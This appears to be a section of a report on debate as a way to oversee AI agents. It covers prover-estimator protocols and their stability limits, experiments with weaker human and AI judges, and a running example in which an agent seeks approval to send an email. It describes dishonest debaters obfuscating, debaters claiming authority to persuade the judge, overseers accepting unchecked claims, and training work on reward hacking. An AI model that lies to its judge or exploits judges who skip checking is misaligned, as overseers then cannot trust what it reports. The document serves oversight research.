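Two later results drop the assumption of unlimited computing power, but each adds a different assumption. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved that an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. One debater writes out its whole argument, the other points to a mistake, and the judge checks only that step, so the number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the argument.

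In the email case, the agent would have to explain why each of the 5,000 records doesn't cancel E. The opponent would read the explanations, find the wrong one for V and point to it. The judge would read that explanation and V.

The method works only if a full argument exists that a person could check with enough time, and if the debaters can predict how a person would judge each step. Even a constant number of judgments can be very large. When people's judgments vary, the judge needs repeated samples of the disputed judgment, and how many depends on how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in those judgments. With the sensitivity set to 1, the constants in the paper's protocol give about 20 million samples. So the theorem describes how the number of judgments grows, but doesn't show that a company could afford them.

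Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, avoid writing out the whole argument. Their protocol, which they corrected in July 2026, puts the burden of finding an error on the side that makes the claim:

1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for each of them.
3. The prover chooses one and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
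4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

If one of 100 claims is false and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which, the estimator can give each claim a 1% chance of being false. The prover can't reliably show that any of these estimates is far off, so it gains very little from obfuscation.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator can do this without much more computation than the prover. They also proved that an honest prover wins if it can answer all the smaller claims and its argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ (rho) if the following holds for every ε (epsilon):

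if each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, then *P*(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρε

When two thirds of the studies in a field find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find this has a ρ of 4, however many studies there are. But suppose the agent argues that the email is permitted because none of 5,000 records withdraws E. A single false claim would overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 5,000. Repeatedly splitting the records in half makes ρ only 2 at each step, but takes 13 steps. The number of debates needed to give useful feedback in training can grow like ρ^*d*, where *d* is the number of steps. Here that is 2^13, or 8,192, more than the number of records.

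So the theorem helps least with approvals that rest on the absence of a record. When stability is missing, it still fails safely, because an honest estimator can defeat a wrong argument. But the protocol then rejects some correct arguments too, so an overseer that relied on it would refuse some acceptable actions. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so it doesn't ensure the right verdict on any particular email.

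### Experiments with less informed judges

The first experiment, by Irving and colleagues, used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that could see only six pixels. With randomly chosen pixels, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. The liar had to commit to a false answer at the start, and without that rule the honest debater won only 74.4%. An overseer could apply a similar rule by making the agent state its reasons for an action before it sees the objections.

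Later experiments often let both debaters read a text that the judge can't see. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results. Debate worked better than a single adviser in a 2023 study of this kind, and a 2024 study found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges. When no information was hidden, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. These results are encouraging for oversight, since a judge that hasn't read the store is missing information too.

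*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes a version of debate in which the judge decides from the debate alone, without seeing the text. Some strategies in that experiment were instructions for a debater to present itself as the leading authority on the topic. An overseer that can open the cited records has less need to rely on such claims.

Carro and colleagues tested a gap in expertise instead. Their 507 non-expert human judges chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers, with three turns each of up to 100 words, and the judges chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, only a little better than chance. With a single adviser, which argued for the true answer in some sessions and the false one in others, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Weighted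 voting by several judges reached 65.3%.

AI judges improved less consistently. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The AI judges started with much higher scores than the people, so they had less room to improve.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. On coding and logic tasks, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, judges checked far less after the critic spoke and treated its objections as evidence in themselves. An overseer might likewise accept the claim "E has expired" without opening a record.

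In that study, one independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), however, found that rebuttals helped a weakened judge during training. When the weakened judge saw an answer, a critique and a rebuttal, it was almost as accurate as a stronger judge that saw only an answer and a critique. Rebuttals should matter for permissions too, because without one the agent could not cite a record that restored the exemption after V.

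Debate may be needlessly adversarial when the agent has simply lost a record. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that experts work through their disagreement together instead of defending fixed positions, while a weaker judge watches. An agent that lost V in a compaction could stop arguing for the email as soon as the other model found V. But two models trying to agree might stop looking too soon.

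A company can test its opponent on the same planted cases it uses for its overseer, and count the decisive records the opponent finds that the overseer missed. It could also have the opponent cite some records that don't support its objection, to see whether the overseer opens them.
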